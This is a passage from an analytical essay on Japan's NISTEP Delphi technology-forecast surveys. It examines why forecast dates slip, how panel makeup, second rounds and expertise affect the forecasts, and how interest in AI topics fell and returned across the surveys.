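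None of these tests applies directly to the Japanese dates. The rule concerns one person's probability for a fixed date, whereas NISTEP publishes the median answer of a newly recruited group. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that a series of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely for some rational person, unless we know how uncertain that person was. Respondents to the Japanese survey each give one date and are not asked how uncertain they are.

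Forecasts of economic growth also differ from technology forecasts because growth in a given year becomes known soon after the year ends. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) found strong evidence that forecasters' uncertainty shrinks as that date approaches, as Bayesian learning predicts. A technology has no such date, so the arrival of a metastasis drug can be as uncertain after 20 years of waiting as it was at the start.

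### How honest dates slip

If a topic has a 4.5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before, the chance that it is still outstanding after 15 years is 0.955^15, or about one half. A forecaster who knows this would correctly put the median arrival date 15 years ahead.

Suppose 100 topics each have a 4.5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and a forecaster correctly puts the median arrival date 15 years ahead. After five years, about 21 of the topics have arrived. The other 79 still have the same yearly chance, so their median is still 15 years ahead. A committee that asks about them again will receive dates five years later than before, a slippage rate of 1 for every remaining topic, although the forecaster has made no mistake. If the committee repeats the survey every five years, about 40 topics will remain after 20 years, and each of their dates will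 have slipped four times.

The rule about revisions holds throughout. Each topic starts with a 50 percent chance of arriving by year 15. By year five, 21 percent of topics have arrived, so their probability is now 100 percent. The others have ten years left, and their chance of arriving in time has fallen to 37 percent. The average is 0.21 × 100 + 0.79 × 37, which is still about 50 percent. A few large upward revisions balance many smaller downward ones, but anyone who looks only at the unfinished topics sees only the downward ones.

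Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. With three days left and an even chance of a gaffe each day, his chance of winning is one in eight. If he avoids a gaffe each day, it rises to a quarter, then a half, then certainty. Someone who saw only this outcome would think the forecasts had been too pessimistic from the start. But the starting figure was low because it also accounted for the outcomes in which he makes a gaffe and his chance falls to zero.

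So a single long delay is weak evidence of bias. In this model, about 22 percent of topics with a 15-year median would still be unrealized after 33 years, the interval between the 1977 and 2010 surveys. If all 656 topics in the 1977 survey had followed the model, more than 140 would have had a history like that of metastasis.

A constant yearly chance of success gives a slippage rate of 1, and the repeated topics of the sixth survey had a rate of 1.26. The excess is not necessarily a mistake either, because nobody knows the yearly chance in advance. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be of an easier kind, with a median wait of 9 years, or a harder kind, with a median wait of 28. The combined median is about 15.1 years. If five years pass without success, the probability that the problem is of the harder kind rises to about 56%, since easier problems tend to be solved sooner, and the median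 remaining wait grows to 16.4 years. The forecast year therefore moves 6.3 years later in five years, a slippage rate of 1.26.

The calculation shows that modest doubt about how hard a problem is is enough to produce a slip of 6.3 years. It is not evidence that respondents reasoned this way, because the figures of 9 and 28 years were chosen to match the sixth survey's average. With medians of 7 and 40 years, the same calculation gives a slip of about eight and a half years.

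### Following every topic

A proper test has to cover the whole original list, including the topics that came true. The constant-chance model implies that about 240 of the fifth survey's 1,149 topics should have arrived within five years. The sixth survey's committees repeated 380 topics unchanged, revised another 233 and dropped more than 500. If about 240 of the original topics had come true by then, the slip in the repeated ones was about as large as expected, but if only 50 had, the respondents were much too optimistic. NISTEP's panels first checked the fifth survey's topics in 2009, too late to settle the question.

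The 20-year checks allow a coarser comparison. If the median wait is 15 years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, about 60 percent of topics should have arrived after 20 years. The table compares this with the results of the first five surveys, counted strictly (only fully realized topics) and generously (partly realized topics too). It also gives the median wait that would produce each share if the chance were constant and exactly 20 years had passed.

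| Survey | Strict count | Implied median wait | Generous count | Implied median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 42 years | 64% | 14 years |
| 1977 | 21% | 59 years | 63% | 14 years |
| 1982 | 20% | 62 years | 71% | 11 years |
| 1987 | 16% | 80 years | 71% | 11 years |
| 1992 | 10% | 130 years | 68% | 12 years |

The 1977 row corrects an error in the figures from the Institute for Future Engineering, which list 63 percent of that survey's topics as partly realized and another 21 percent as fully realized. *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*, by Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues, reports that 114 of the 549 topics had come true, 232 had partly come true and 203 had not, so 63 percent is the combined share of fully and partly realized topics. The unrealized share in the 1990s was therefore 37 percent, not 16, and it did not double by 2004 as it appears to in the uncorrected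 figures.

On the generous count, the respondents look well calibrated or even slightly cautious. On the strict count, their dates look far too early, since topics forecast for 15 years ahead would typically have taken 40 to 130 years. The two counts differ too much to show whether the dates were biased, but they do show that the dates cannot be about right if the topics had to come true as written.

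Even the generous figures slightly overstate the respondents' accuracy, because the checks left out distant topics that had not yet come true. For the first survey, NISTEP assessed 530 of the 644 topics. Counting the other 114 as unrealized lowers the generous share from 64 to about 53 percent, below the model's 60. In NISTEP's 2004 check of the fourth survey, after 17 years, the same correction lowers the share from 66 to 58 percent, above the model's 54. The corrected shares differ only slightly from the model's, and in opposite directions.

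The benchmark is also questionable because it assumes a constant yearly chance of success, which suits problems that depend on a lucky discovery better than projects built in stages, such as a tunnel or a satellite network. Completion dates for staged projects should fall closer to the forecast. If two thirds of topics arrived within five years of a date set 15 years ahead, with normally distributed errors, about 84 percent would be finished after 20 years. Against that benchmark, even the generous record would suggest that the forecasts were too optimistic.

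For its 2022 assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering divided the seventh survey's topics into those carried over unchanged from the sixth, those with a higher target or a later stage of development, and new ones. Realization rates for each group, measured against the original dates, would come close to the proper test, but the overall rate of about 70 percent combines all three groups.

### Goals that move after a success

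Sometimes a topic looks stuck because the committee has raised the target. The 233 revised topics in the sixth survey had a higher target value or had moved to a later stage, for instance from development to practical use. In the fifth survey, respondents expected gene therapy for an inherited form of high cholesterol to be developed in 2011. In the sixth, they expected it to be widely used in 2014. A chart would show this as a three-year delay, even though the second date is for a later stage. NISTEP lists similar cases, such as high-capacity rechargeable batteries and three-dimensional television.

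Changes of this kind explain much of the shape of the solar series. But raised targets cannot explain the 6.3-year average, because NISTEP calculated it from topics the committees had not changed.

A goal can also become harder to meet while its wording stays the same. "Effective measures against cancer metastasis" sets no threshold, and respondents may expect more of an effective measure once medicine has improved. *A framework for the development of effective anti-metastatic agents* attributes about 90 percent of cancer deaths to metastatic disease and notes that, despite effective immunotherapies, most patients with advanced cancer still die of the disease or of complications from treatment. A doctor in 1977 might have called some of those therapies a success against metastasis, but a doctor who sees patients die after receiving them probably would not. Yokoo describes a related pattern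 in earlier progress, when early detection and prompt treatment became feasible for some cancers but preventing spread remained an unsolved problem.

### A form with a middle

The forecast dates may partly reflect the questionnaire. In the fifth survey, according to NISTEP, about 80 percent of topics had a forecast year between 2001 and 2010. In the sixth, Kuwahara and colleagues report that three quarters fell between 2006 and 2015. Both windows ran from 10 to 19 years after respondents filled in the form. Both forms covered 30 years, so the midpoint was 15 years away. Someone with no strong view about artificial photosynthesis could easily choose a date near that midpoint, and the second round would pull others towards it.

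If respondents anchored on the middle of the form, the slippage rate would be 1 even if nobody thought about the technology. Anchoring can't fully explain the pattern, because topics with near dates came true much more often than topics with distant ones, and the slip varied by field. Dates would also bunch in the middle without anchoring, because committees asked to cover the next 30 years will tend to choose developments that seem neither imminent nor remote. Giving half the respondents a form that ended ten years sooner would separate the two explanations. If they gave earlier dates for the same topics, the form was influencing their answers.

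### Optimism and advocacy

The best evidence that experts were simply too optimistic is that the longest-range forecasts in the first two surveys came true less often than their dates implied. NISTEP counted the successes too, so this result isn't biased by looking only at unfinished topics, but it covers a small part of the record.

The sixth survey provides weaker evidence that something shifted the whole panel at once. Research produces good news as well as bad, so some unfinished topics should have looked much closer after five years. Instead, 342 of the 382 dates slipped by at least three years, in fields as different as space and farming. Respondents also rated the same topics less important, by 5.8 points out of 100 on average. A general loss of confidence would fit both changes, and it would mean that the 1992 dates were too optimistic or the 1997 dates too pessimistic.

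A more pointed version of the same charge is that specialists use their forecasts as advocacy. They depend on research money, and a date about 15 years away suits them because it is near enough to justify a grant but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. Some answers in the sixth survey fit this explanation. Life scientists, who would supply motors based on biological energy conversion, expected them in 2016, while the production engineers who would use them expected them in 2021. The answers on metastasis fit less well. Health respondents gave the topic an importance of 91 and life scientists gave it 76, but both groups expected success in 2013.

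Advocacy and honest optimism would produce the same pattern of forecast dates. If specialists always forecast 15 years when the true median was 30, their dates would slip by one year every year, and only about 37 percent of their topics, instead of 60 percent, would arrive within 20 years. Checking the outcomes of every topic on the list would show that the forecasts were too early, but not why. Finding the motive would require comparing the dates given by people who stand to gain from a technology with those given by equally knowledgeable people who do not.

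## How much does a forecast depend on who answers?

Two groups of specialists who answer the same question in the same survey can give forecast years three or four years apart. That gap is large enough to matter, since forecasts slipped by an average of 6.3 years between Japan's fifth and sixth surveys. The published medians do not show how much of a change between surveys comes from experts revising their forecasts and how much comes from different experts answering.

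### Splitting a change into three parts

A hypothetical topic appears in two surveys five years apart, with a harder target the second time. Organisers do not normally ask the original respondents the original question again, or ask the new respondents both the original and the revised question. If they did both, they would have four forecast years.

| | When | Who answers | Question | Forecast year (invented) |
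|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First survey | Old panel | Old | 2030 |
| B | Second survey | Old panel | Old | 2033 |
| C | Second survey | New panel | Old | 2031 |
| D | Second survey | New panel | New | 2036 |

The total change is the sum of three parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A measures how far the same people changed their forecasts, C − B is the effect of replacing them, and D − C is the effect of the new question. Here they sum to 3 − 2 + 5 = 6 years. NISTEP would publish only 2030 and 2036, which gives a slippage rate of 1.2, although the original respondents had slipped at a rate of 0.6 and the new panel was more optimistic than the old one. The split depends a little on the order of the steps. If the old panel had answered the harder question before it was replaced, the parts could be different, because the two panels may react to that question differently.

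When a committee repeats a topic word for word, C and D are the same, which makes the sixth survey's 380 repeated topics so useful. Their average slip still combines experts' changes of mind with changes in the panel's membership, because nobody went back to the fifth survey's respondents.

The topic's wording, the mix of experts and the response rate all changed between the seventh survey and the eighth. The seventh survey's topic was that effective means of preventing metastasis would come into practical use. The eighth survey's topic was an effective technique for preventing metastasis, with separate dates for technical and social realization. According to NISTEP, the share of company staff fell from 31 to 27 percent, the share from independent public research bodies rose from 14 to 19 percent, and the response rate to the first questionnaire fell from 86 to 63 percent. Comparing the two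 surveys' dates cannot show which of these changes affected the forecasts.

### One question, two panels

Two fields answered the metastasis topic separately, so comparing their forecasts directly measures the panel's effect. The two dates Yokoo listed were four years apart in 1982, three in 1987 and four in 1992. Both dates moved later with each survey, and the gap between fields was nearly as large as the shift from one survey to the next.

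Comparing the later date from 1987 (2005) with the earlier date from 1992 (2007) gives a slip of two years, a rate of 0.4. Comparing the earlier date from 1987 (2002) with the later date from 1992 (2011) gives nine years, a rate of 1.8. The two earlier dates are five years apart, and the two later dates are six years apart. A chart that switched fields between surveys could therefore show a technology getting closer or receding quickly when neither had happened.

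Fields disagree much more about importance than about dates. In *技術予測の変化と差異*, a paper on changes in solar power forecasts, Tsukahara (1998) follows the survey topic of an orbiting power station that would beam solar energy to earth. In the second survey, 4 percent of energy respondents and 49 percent of space respondents gave it the top importance rating, but the energy respondents forecast it for 2005 and the space respondents for 2003. In the third survey, 8 percent of energy respondents and 51 percent of space respondents gave it the top rating. Space respondents forecast it for 2008, and energy respondents did not expect it by 2010.

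Tsukahara doubts that differences in expertise can explain such a wide gap in importance. The suggested explanation is that a technology's developers see its importance from the start, while its potential users see it only once success is near. If so, giving users more information will not close the gap, and changing the mix of developers and users will distort the importance index more than the forecast dates.

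### How much is chance?

Even two panels drawn from the same pool of specialists would give slightly different medians. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a median, which is the typical size of its chance error, is about

0.93 × interquartile range ÷ √(number of answers)

The 0.93 is 1.253 divided by 1.349. The standard error of a median is 1.253 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of answers, and the interquartile range of a bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations.

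The tenth survey had on average 64 answers per topic in the first round and 29 in the second. The most common interquartile range for social realization in the first round was ten years, according to *中長期的な科学技術予測における専門家見解の収れん傾向* (Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara, 2015), a short paper on that survey. With that spread, the standard error of the median is 9.3 ÷ √64, or 1.2 years, for 64 answers and 9.3 ÷ √29, or 1.7 years, for 29. If separate panels of those sizes answered two surveys, the difference between their medians would have a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.7²), or about 2.1 years.

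Two such medians must therefore differ by about four years before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Over a five-year interval, a difference of 2.1 years changes the slippage rate by 0.4. A topic whose date had not really moved could easily have a rate of 0.5 or −0.5.

The gaps between the two fields' metastasis forecasts are probably larger than chance would produce, because the early panels were bigger. The fifth survey had 2,385 respondents in 16 fields, or about 150 per field. If 100 people in each field answered the topic and the interquartile range was ten years, the difference between the fields would have a standard error of 1.3 years. The actual gap was four years, about three times that. But both fields forecast 2013 in the sixth survey, so the gap isn't constant and can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed number of years.

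Chance cannot explain the 6.3-year average across 382 pairs of dates, because most random variation cancels out over so many topics. Random variation is a serious problem, however, for anyone interpreting the date of a single technology. The formula also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a random sample of specialists and the respondents are volunteers.

### What the second round does

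Organisers ask the same people again only in the second round of a Delphi survey, just weeks after the first and after showing them the group's answers. For the tenth survey, they approached 5,237 people in September 2014 about 932 topics, and 4,309 replied. In October they asked those 4,309 again, and 1,933 replied. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds and counted a median as moved only if it changed by more than a year.

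The forecast year for technical realization moved later for 22 percent of topics and earlier for 6 percent. For social realization, the shares were 25 and 6 percent. Most delays were two or three years. The interquartile range narrowed for 41 percent of topics on technical realization and 57 percent on social realization.

These changes came from a minority of the answers, as respondents left 85 percent of their technical dates and 82 percent of their social dates unchanged. When they did change a date, they moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. They rarely changed their other answers, such as importance, where about 95 percent stayed the same.

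Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that the first-round dates were slightly optimistic. The changes between rounds fit at least as well with a tendency for answers to move towards ten years ahead. Among people who answered both rounds, 225 topics had a first-round median of 2020 for technical realization, and 85 of these moved later while 8 moved earlier. Of the 387 topics with a median of 2025, 301 did not move. Of the 82 with a median between 2026 and 2030, 29 moved earlier and 18 later.

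The tenth survey helps with the earlier question of whether respondents simply choose the middle of the form. Respondents could name any year up to 2050, so the middle was about 2032, but their answers clustered around 2025 for technical realization and 2030 for social realization. This suggests they were drawn to a round number of years ahead rather than to the middle of the form.

In the eighth survey, the second round moved the forecasts for some distant topics several years later. The forecast year for a general-purpose quantum computer moved from 2024 to 2030, as did the year for artificial photosynthesis more efficient than a plant's. The date for a way to prevent neurodegenerative disease moved from 2022 to 2030. On average, technical dates moved 0.9 years later and social dates 1.9 years later.

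The spread of answers in the eighth survey also shrank more than before, to about two thirds of its first-round width, compared with 77 percent in the seventh. NISTEP suggests this happened because asking for two separate dates made it easier for respondents to picture the stage in question, and because the form offered only ten-year boxes for dates after 2015. The wide boxes also make individual shifts imprecise, so the jump to 2030 for quantum computers may be much larger or smaller than six years.

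### People who answered only once

Fewer than half of the tenth survey's respondents returned for the second round, so comparing the rounds partly means comparing different people. Yokoo and Koshiba separated the effect of this change in respondents from the effect of people revising their forecasts. The table shows the share of topics for which the median differed by more than a year.

| Comparison | Technical realization | Social realization |
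|---|---|---|
| All first-round answers and all second-round answers | 28% | 31% |
| The same people, before and after | 24% | 27% |
| First-round answers of people who answered once and people who answered twice | 51% | 59% |

The difference between people who dropped out and those who stayed was larger than the difference between the two rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba infer that a survey needs a much higher response rate in its second round before anyone can attribute the change to repetition.

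However, much of the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Each topic had about 31 answers from people who answered once and 33 from people who answered twice. If the answers on a topic have a ten-year interquartile range, the difference between the medians has a standard error of 2.3 years, so about two thirds of topics would differ by more than a year even if the groups held identical views. With a five-year range, more typical of technical dates, about 40 percent would. The observed 59 and 51 percent are close to these figures. These estimates are rough because answers bunch on years such as 2020 and 2025, but Yokoo and Koshiba found a statistically significant difference for only about a tenth of topics.

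Even so, people who answered twice tended to give later dates in the first round than those who dropped out, before they had seen anybody else's answers. Some of the apparent move to later dates between rounds therefore happened because more optimistic people left. Among people who answered both times, the technical date moved later for 16 percent of topics instead of 22, and the social date for 17 percent instead of 25.

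Those who stayed also rated themselves as slightly less expert. For an average topic, 12 percent of them claimed "high" expertise, compared with 16 percent of those who left. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) found the reverse in the German survey Delphi '98. In most of its twelve fields, the less expert respondents were less likely to take part again.

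The Japanese result may be partly due to how many topics people answered. Those who stayed had answered 16 topics each in the first round, and those who left had answered 12. People who answer more topics probably stray further from their own subject and rate their expertise lower on the extra ones, without knowing any less about their own field.

### Why the tenth survey does not line up with the others

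Up to the ninth survey, more than 80 percent of respondents also answered the second round, and NISTEP published the second-round results. For the tenth survey, it published the first-round results, and the figure of about 4,300 respondents in the table of waves is for that round.

The organisers wanted to keep the minority opinions that a second round tends to erase. Yokoo and Koshiba give the example of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at temperatures much higher than physicists had thought possible. A few months before these materials were discovered in 1986, some respondents to the fourth survey wrote comments suggesting that they might arrive early, but the published median could not reflect this.

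The case for keeping minority views is reasonable, but NISTEP could have published both rounds side by side in the main results. The eleventh survey again asked the same people the same questions twice, and 5,352 answered the second round, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Research on Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Forecasting* (2020). The tenth survey's forecast dates therefore cannot be compared directly with those from the surveys before or after it.

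Based on Yokoo and Koshiba's counts of how far each median moved, the second round pushed the average technical date about half a year later and the average social date about two thirds of a year later. In the eighth survey, where most people returned, the shifts were 0.9 and 1.9 years. Comparing the ninth survey with the tenth therefore probably understates the slippage rate by 0.1 to 0.4, and comparing the tenth with the eleventh overstates it by a similar amount.

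The effect on the spread is greater. In the tenth survey, the most common interquartile range for social realization was ten years in the first round and five in the second. A chart of the published ranges would suggest that experts became much less certain about the future in 2015 and more certain again by 2019.

Respondents to the tenth survey also answered a narrower range of topics. In the ninth survey, one person typically answered 40 to 70 percent of a field's topics, whereas half of the tenth survey's respondents answered topics from only one subfield. Yokoo and Koshiba infer that the tenth panel knew its topics better, although the self-ratings changed by only about five percentage points.

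### Do better experts give better dates?

If expertise improves forecasts, the organisers should count only the best-informed answers. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) analysed the fifth survey, whose respondents ranged from specialists to people who knew much less about the topic. They concluded that the results would be more reliable if the groups included only experts. Tsukahara reports that the improvement comes from keeping people who rate their own expertise as high or medium.

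About 60 percent of the answers in the tenth survey came from people who rated themselves "low", so under that rule a topic with 64 answers would keep about 26. With a ten-year range, the standard error of the median would rise from 1.2 years to 1.8. Excluding these people is worthwhile only if the remaining experts agree more closely or are less biased.

Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) suggests that people who rate their expertise highly are more biased. In the German survey of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998, the more highly people rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those with top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. This is some evidence that their optimism comes partly from advocacy.

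Tichy thinks the experts were optimistic because they were involved and because they underestimated how hard it is to realize an innovation and get people to adopt it. The bias was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. That fits the explanation, since the hard part of such innovations is usually persuading people to adopt them, and specialists in the technology have no special insight into that. Tichy accepts self-rating as a way of choosing experts but recommends including experts with different grades, types of knowledge and employers.

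Kondo and Hiromatsu would narrow the panel, while Tichy would widen it. They could both be right about what they measured, because a group can agree closely and still be five years too early. When Kondo and Hiromatsu published, the fifth survey was only about five years old and few of its dates had come due, so they could not have checked reliability against many outcomes. Tichy's finding is limited too, because top experts can be more hopeful than their colleagues without being wrong. But the longest-range dates in Japan's first two surveys were generally too early, so the more cautious respondents are probably more reliable on distant topics.

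Specialists in the eighth survey rated the benefits of their own fields more highly than outsiders did, and NISTEP tested how much this bias mattered. The two groups nearly agreed about the level of Japan's research.

NISTEP then adjusted the specialists' benefit scores as if outsiders' scores had made up a third of the weight. If specialists gave an area 8 out of 10 and outsiders gave it 6, the adjustment factor was (2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 6) ÷ 8, or 0.92. Before the adjustment, 64 of the 130 areas counted as highly beneficial. Afterwards, 54 of them still did, and the number in space, ocean and earth science had fallen by half.

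Insider bias therefore seems to have little effect on the overall ranking but a large effect on one group of fields. This doesn't contradict Tichy, because NISTEP did not ask the outsiders for dates. The "specialists" were also not top experts, as 60 percent of their self-ratings were "low".

Expertise also affects who changes their answers in the second round. The study of Delphi '98 found that people with greater expertise were less willing to join the average opinion. In South Korea, Yoon and Lee (1998), in *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes*, found that the more expert panellists were more confident in their answers and that the less expert group's opinions converged more. If Kondo and Hiromatsu are right, the second round does little harm, because the best-informed people keep their answers while others change theirs. If Tichy is right, the people who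 keep their answers are the most optimistic, and seeing the group's more cautious answers does not make them less optimistic.

A change in the mix of employers would probably have a modest effect on forecast dates. Between the tenth and eleventh surveys, the share of company staff fell by 21 percentage points, while the share from academic institutions rose from 49 to 67 percent. Suppose company staff gave dates three years earlier than everyone else. The drop in their share would then move the average date back by 0.21 × 3, or about 0.6 years. For the average to move by three years, company staff would have to give dates about 14 years earlier than the rest. Changes in respondents' fields, as in the metastasis topic, or in the number of people who reply seem to pose a greater risk of distorting the dates. The same caution applies to surveys of AI researchers, whose respondents also change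 from wave to wave.

Choosing between a narrow panel and a wide one requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. *A Study on the Analysis of Validity and Reliability* (2009), which examined Korean forecasts in information technology and biotechnology, found that accuracy and precision differed significantly by field and level of expertise in only some of its comparisons. Japan could run a larger test by grouping the fifth survey's answers by respondents' self-rated expertise and comparing each group's forecast dates with the actual ones. Someone would first have to establish the year each development arrived, which the 2009 panels did not record.

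## Why did artificial intelligence drop out of Japan's surveys and return?

Respondents can forecast dates only for the topics that a committee chooses, so the people who write the questions also shape the results. The committees lost interest in artificial intelligence (AI) and regained it within forty years, though a simple count of topics exaggerates the change. In 2019, when interest in AI had returned, respondents gave it dates much like those for robots and communication networks.

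### Counting the topics

Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent, 人工知能. They found 122 topics, none from the first three surveys. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their lists and the size of each survey. The importance index runs from 0 to 100.

| Survey | Topics naming AI | Share of all topics | Average importance of those topics |
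|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1987) | 13 | 1.2% | 63 |
| 5 (1992) | 14 | 1.2% | 62 |
| 6 (1997) | 10 | 0.9% | 58 |
| 7 (2001) | 5 | 0.5% | 54 |
| 8 (2005) | 1 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 9 (2010) | 0 | 0% | – |
| 10 (2015) | 6 | 0.6% | 65 |
| 11 (2019) | 29 | 4.1% | 74 |
| 12 (2025) | 44 | 5.3% | 79 |

AI's share of topics in the twelfth survey is more than four times its earlier peak. Committees choose the topics and respondents rate their importance, yet the importance scores for AI fell and rose with the number of AI topics. At first sight, both groups seem to have lost interest in AI at the same time.

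The fall in AI scores during the 1990s is weaker evidence of a change specific to AI than it looks, because scores for many other topics fell too. Topics repeated unchanged from the fifth survey to the sixth lost 5.8 points on average, while the AI topics lost about four. Part of the later rise may also come from the change in scoring between the eleventh and twelfth surveys.

### Two booms and a slow decline

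Histories of AI usually describe three booms, the first of which ended before Japan began its surveys. Kishimoto and Tomizawa date the second from 1980 and the third from 2010, and they interpret the number of AI topics in the surveys as reflecting both booms after a delay. Because topics are written before a survey is published, they place the writing of the 1987 topics in the early 1980s, near the start of the second boom. By the same reasoning, the rise that began in the 2015 survey reflects the start of the third.

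The 1980s topics fit the ideas of that decade. Much of the excitement about AI then concerned expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers for such work. The 1987 committee, for example, asked about a teaching system with the knowledge of a veteran teacher.

The argument about timing is weaker. Kishimoto and Tomizawa assign every AI topic from 1987 to 2005 to the second boom, although the number of AI topics had been falling since 1992. If the boom is defined as lasting for as long as committees mention AI, it will match the surveys by definition. The lag between setting topics and publishing results has also been fairly short in recent surveys. For the twelfth survey, NISTEP had its topics ready by June 2024, eleven months before the results came out.

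Their reading looks stronger when new topics are separated from repeats. They list similar topics from different surveys together, so the repeats are easy to see. All 13 AI topics in 1987 were the first of their kind to name AI. About six were new in 1992, two or three in 1997, one in 2001 (a system for docking ships automatically), and none in 2005. New ideas about AI were therefore already running out in 1992, when the total peaked, and repeated topics kept the total up for some years longer.

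Committees repeat topics because they start from the previous list. According to MEXT, the committees for the eleventh survey worked from the tenth survey's topics, publicly funded research projects, a map of active research areas, and government minutes and press releases collected automatically from the web. Press releases could easily bring enthusiasm into a survey, while research projects are closer to evidence. The finished list does not record which source prompted each topic.

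NISTEP has since tried to shorten the delay. In December 2020 it began polling its network of specialists about technologies they were watching, to give the next committees more recent opinions. It asked 1,914 people, and 1,017 replied. Three such polls collected more than 2,300 answers, many of which concerned AI, including some from people outside computer science. More recent opinions should help committees notice real advances sooner, but will also bring in passing fashions more quickly.

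### AI work under other names

A search for the word "AI" misses any topic that describes the same work in other words. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the eleventh survey's early results for information technology, groups 11 topics under the heading "Data science, AI". Only one of them, on standard tools for developing AI software, contains the word. The other ten cover subjects such as natural conversation, speech recognition, extracting information from images, and the theory of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

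Adding those ten would raise the eleventh survey's count from 29 to 39, or 5.6 percent of its topics. That is more than the 5.3 percent in the twelfth survey, but the twelfth's figure would need a similar correction. The published counts could therefore overstate or understate the growth between the two surveys.

The same problem affects the years when AI seemed to vanish. The ninth survey has no topic naming AI, but it asked when cars would drive themselves on expressways. The search also finds nothing in the 1977 committee's survey, which asked about programming by voice. Specialists who left out the word in 2019, during an AI boom, probably had even less reason to use it in 2005 or 2010.

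The search can also overcount in a boom, because it includes topics that mention AI only in passing. The AI topic with the highest importance score in 2019 was about relieving labour shortages on farms with "AI, IoT, robots and other technology" (IoT means everyday devices connected to the internet). A committee writing the same topic in 2005 might have mentioned only robots. Both errors make the swing look bigger than it was. Counting terms such as "speech recognition", "machine translation" and "automated driving" in the surveys from 2001 to 2010 would show how much interest committees had lost.

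### Enthusiasm or evidence?

The pattern in the table resembles the first part of the hype cycle, a curve that Gartner, an American consulting firm, has used since 1995 to describe expectations of new technologies. A breakthrough attracts attention, publicity raises expectations to a peak, and disappointment lowers them to a trough. Expectations then rise more slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, until it is in ordinary use.

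Critics object mainly that nobody has shown that technologies regularly follow this curve. Its vertical axis has no unit and its stages have no fixed length, so almost any rise and fall will fit it afterwards. Many technologies skip the trough or never climb out of it. Someone in the middle of a boom cannot use the curve to predict whether a fall is coming.

The order of events is more informative about whether interest came from evidence or enthusiasm. Interest based on evidence should rise after something has started to work and last as long as research keeps producing results, whereas enthusiasm can rise because of a promise and collapse while the research continues.

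By this standard, the second boom looks mostly like enthusiasm. Committees asked about integrated circuits joined to living cells, a computer that would stand in for a secretary, and AI to advise families at home, none of which existed. Kishimoto and Tomizawa contrast these with the third boom's topics, which are about particular uses such as diagnosis and drug development.

Respondents in 1987 were more discriminating than the committees. They gave scores of 90 to a robot for work in space and 89 to a system for safe take-off and landing, but only 30 to the family adviser and 36 to a system for predicting social trends without questionnaires.

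Interest in AI then fell even though the field kept producing results. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the next survey had half as many AI topics as the one before. A committee could reasonably have been unimpressed, since a chess program is far from an electronic secretary. It is harder to explain why expert panels in 2009, after judging an old AI topic partly realized, chose 832 topics for the ninth survey and mentioned AI in none of them.

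In the third AI boom, interest rose after the technology had produced results. AIST's *AGIとは？* (2026), an explainer from one of Japan's largest public research institutes, dates the arrival of deep learning to 2012, when it attracted attention for recognising images. The tenth survey, sent out in 2014, had six topics naming AI, and by February 2019 there were 29. MEXT (2025) gives a similar history, in which people recognised after 2010 that AI was effective and then began to use it more widely. The ministry was making the case for AI in research, but the sequence of events is not in much doubt.

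The share of topics naming AI rose by 3.5 percentage points between the tenth and eleventh surveys, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 1.2 points afterwards. Committees had already responded to deep learning, so publicity about chatbots cannot explain most of the increase.

According to AIST, language models that struggled with logical reasoning a few years ago can now solve problems that trouble top mathematicians. Some critics still think that interest in AI has run ahead of results. In the opinion piece *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI companies' recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The progress AIST describes makes that position hard to hold. Companies may still exaggerate other things, but AI is still producing results.

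### Three ideas from the second boom

The committees dropped some topics, such as a workstation that would do a secretary's work. It appeared in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, and its importance score fell from 61 to 53. The idea did not return until 2019, when a committee asked about an AI system that would handle budgets, arrange meetings, and prepare papers and reports. Respondents gave that system an importance score of 73.

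The topic of a chip that understands emotion lasted longer. It first appeared in the sixth survey in 1997 with a score of 64, which fell to 59 in 2001 and 49 in 2005. By the eighth survey, it was the only topic left that named AI. The committees kept including it while respondents lost interest, which fits the habit of starting from the previous list.

The third idea, AI that imitates the way the brain thinks, scored 77 in 1987 and 69 in 1992, when respondents expected it to be realized in 2017. The committee had dropped it by 1997, twenty years before that date, so the reason was not that it had come true. In 2009 an expert panel judged it partly realized, eight years ahead of the forecast. "Partly realized" is a lenient category, especially for a topic about imitating a process that nobody fully understands. But if the verdict was fair, the committees lost interest in a goal that researchers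 were making progress toward.

None of these histories shows a forecast year moving with the boom. Experts gave no dates for topics that had been dropped from the list, so the surveys do not record whether experts became more pessimistic about AI in the 2000s or were simply not asked about it.

### What experts expected in 2019

The eleventh survey does give dates, which can be compared directly with what exists now. The table lists some of the information technology topics from NISTEP's early results.

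| Topic in the eleventh survey | Technical realization | Social realization |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 |
| Conversation that feels natural to a person | 2028 | 2030 |
| Recognising speech and speakers better than people can, in natural surroundings | 2028 | 2030 |
| Doing a secretary's work, including budgets, meetings and reports | 2027 | 2030 |
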